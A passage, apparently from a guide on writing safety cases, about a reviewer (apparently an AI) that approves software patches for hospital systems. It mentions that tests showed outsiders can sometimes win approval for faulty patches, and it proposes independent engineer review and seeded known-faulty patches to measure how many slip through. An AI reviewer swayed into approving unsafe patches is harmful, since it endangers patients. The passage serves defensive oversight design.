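"Cannot harm hospitals" needs more than narrowing, because the tests have shown that an outsider can sometimes win an approval for a faulty patch. Haddon-Cave passes on advice from two safety engineers at the University of York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe, and should say where more work is needed. To control this risk, the company has to add a check that doesn't depend on the reviewer. It could then write:

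A patch can be unsafe even if the reviewer approves it, because outsiders can sometimes influence the verdict and the reviewer can also make mistakes on its own. Before any patch ships, an engineer examines it without first reading the reviewer's explanation. We do not yet know how many faulty patches pass both checks, or how many of those would injure a patient.

None of the three precautions appears in this version. It relies on the engineer's examination, which takes time and may delay an urgent repair, so the company also needs a rule for emergencies. The company doesn't yet know how often faulty patches pass both checks, but it can measure this by slipping patches with known faults into the engineers' queue and setting the build system never to ship them. If 300 such patches were put through both checks and none passed both, the rate would probably be below 1%, at least for faults like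 those in the test. That may still be too high for software that sets drug doses.
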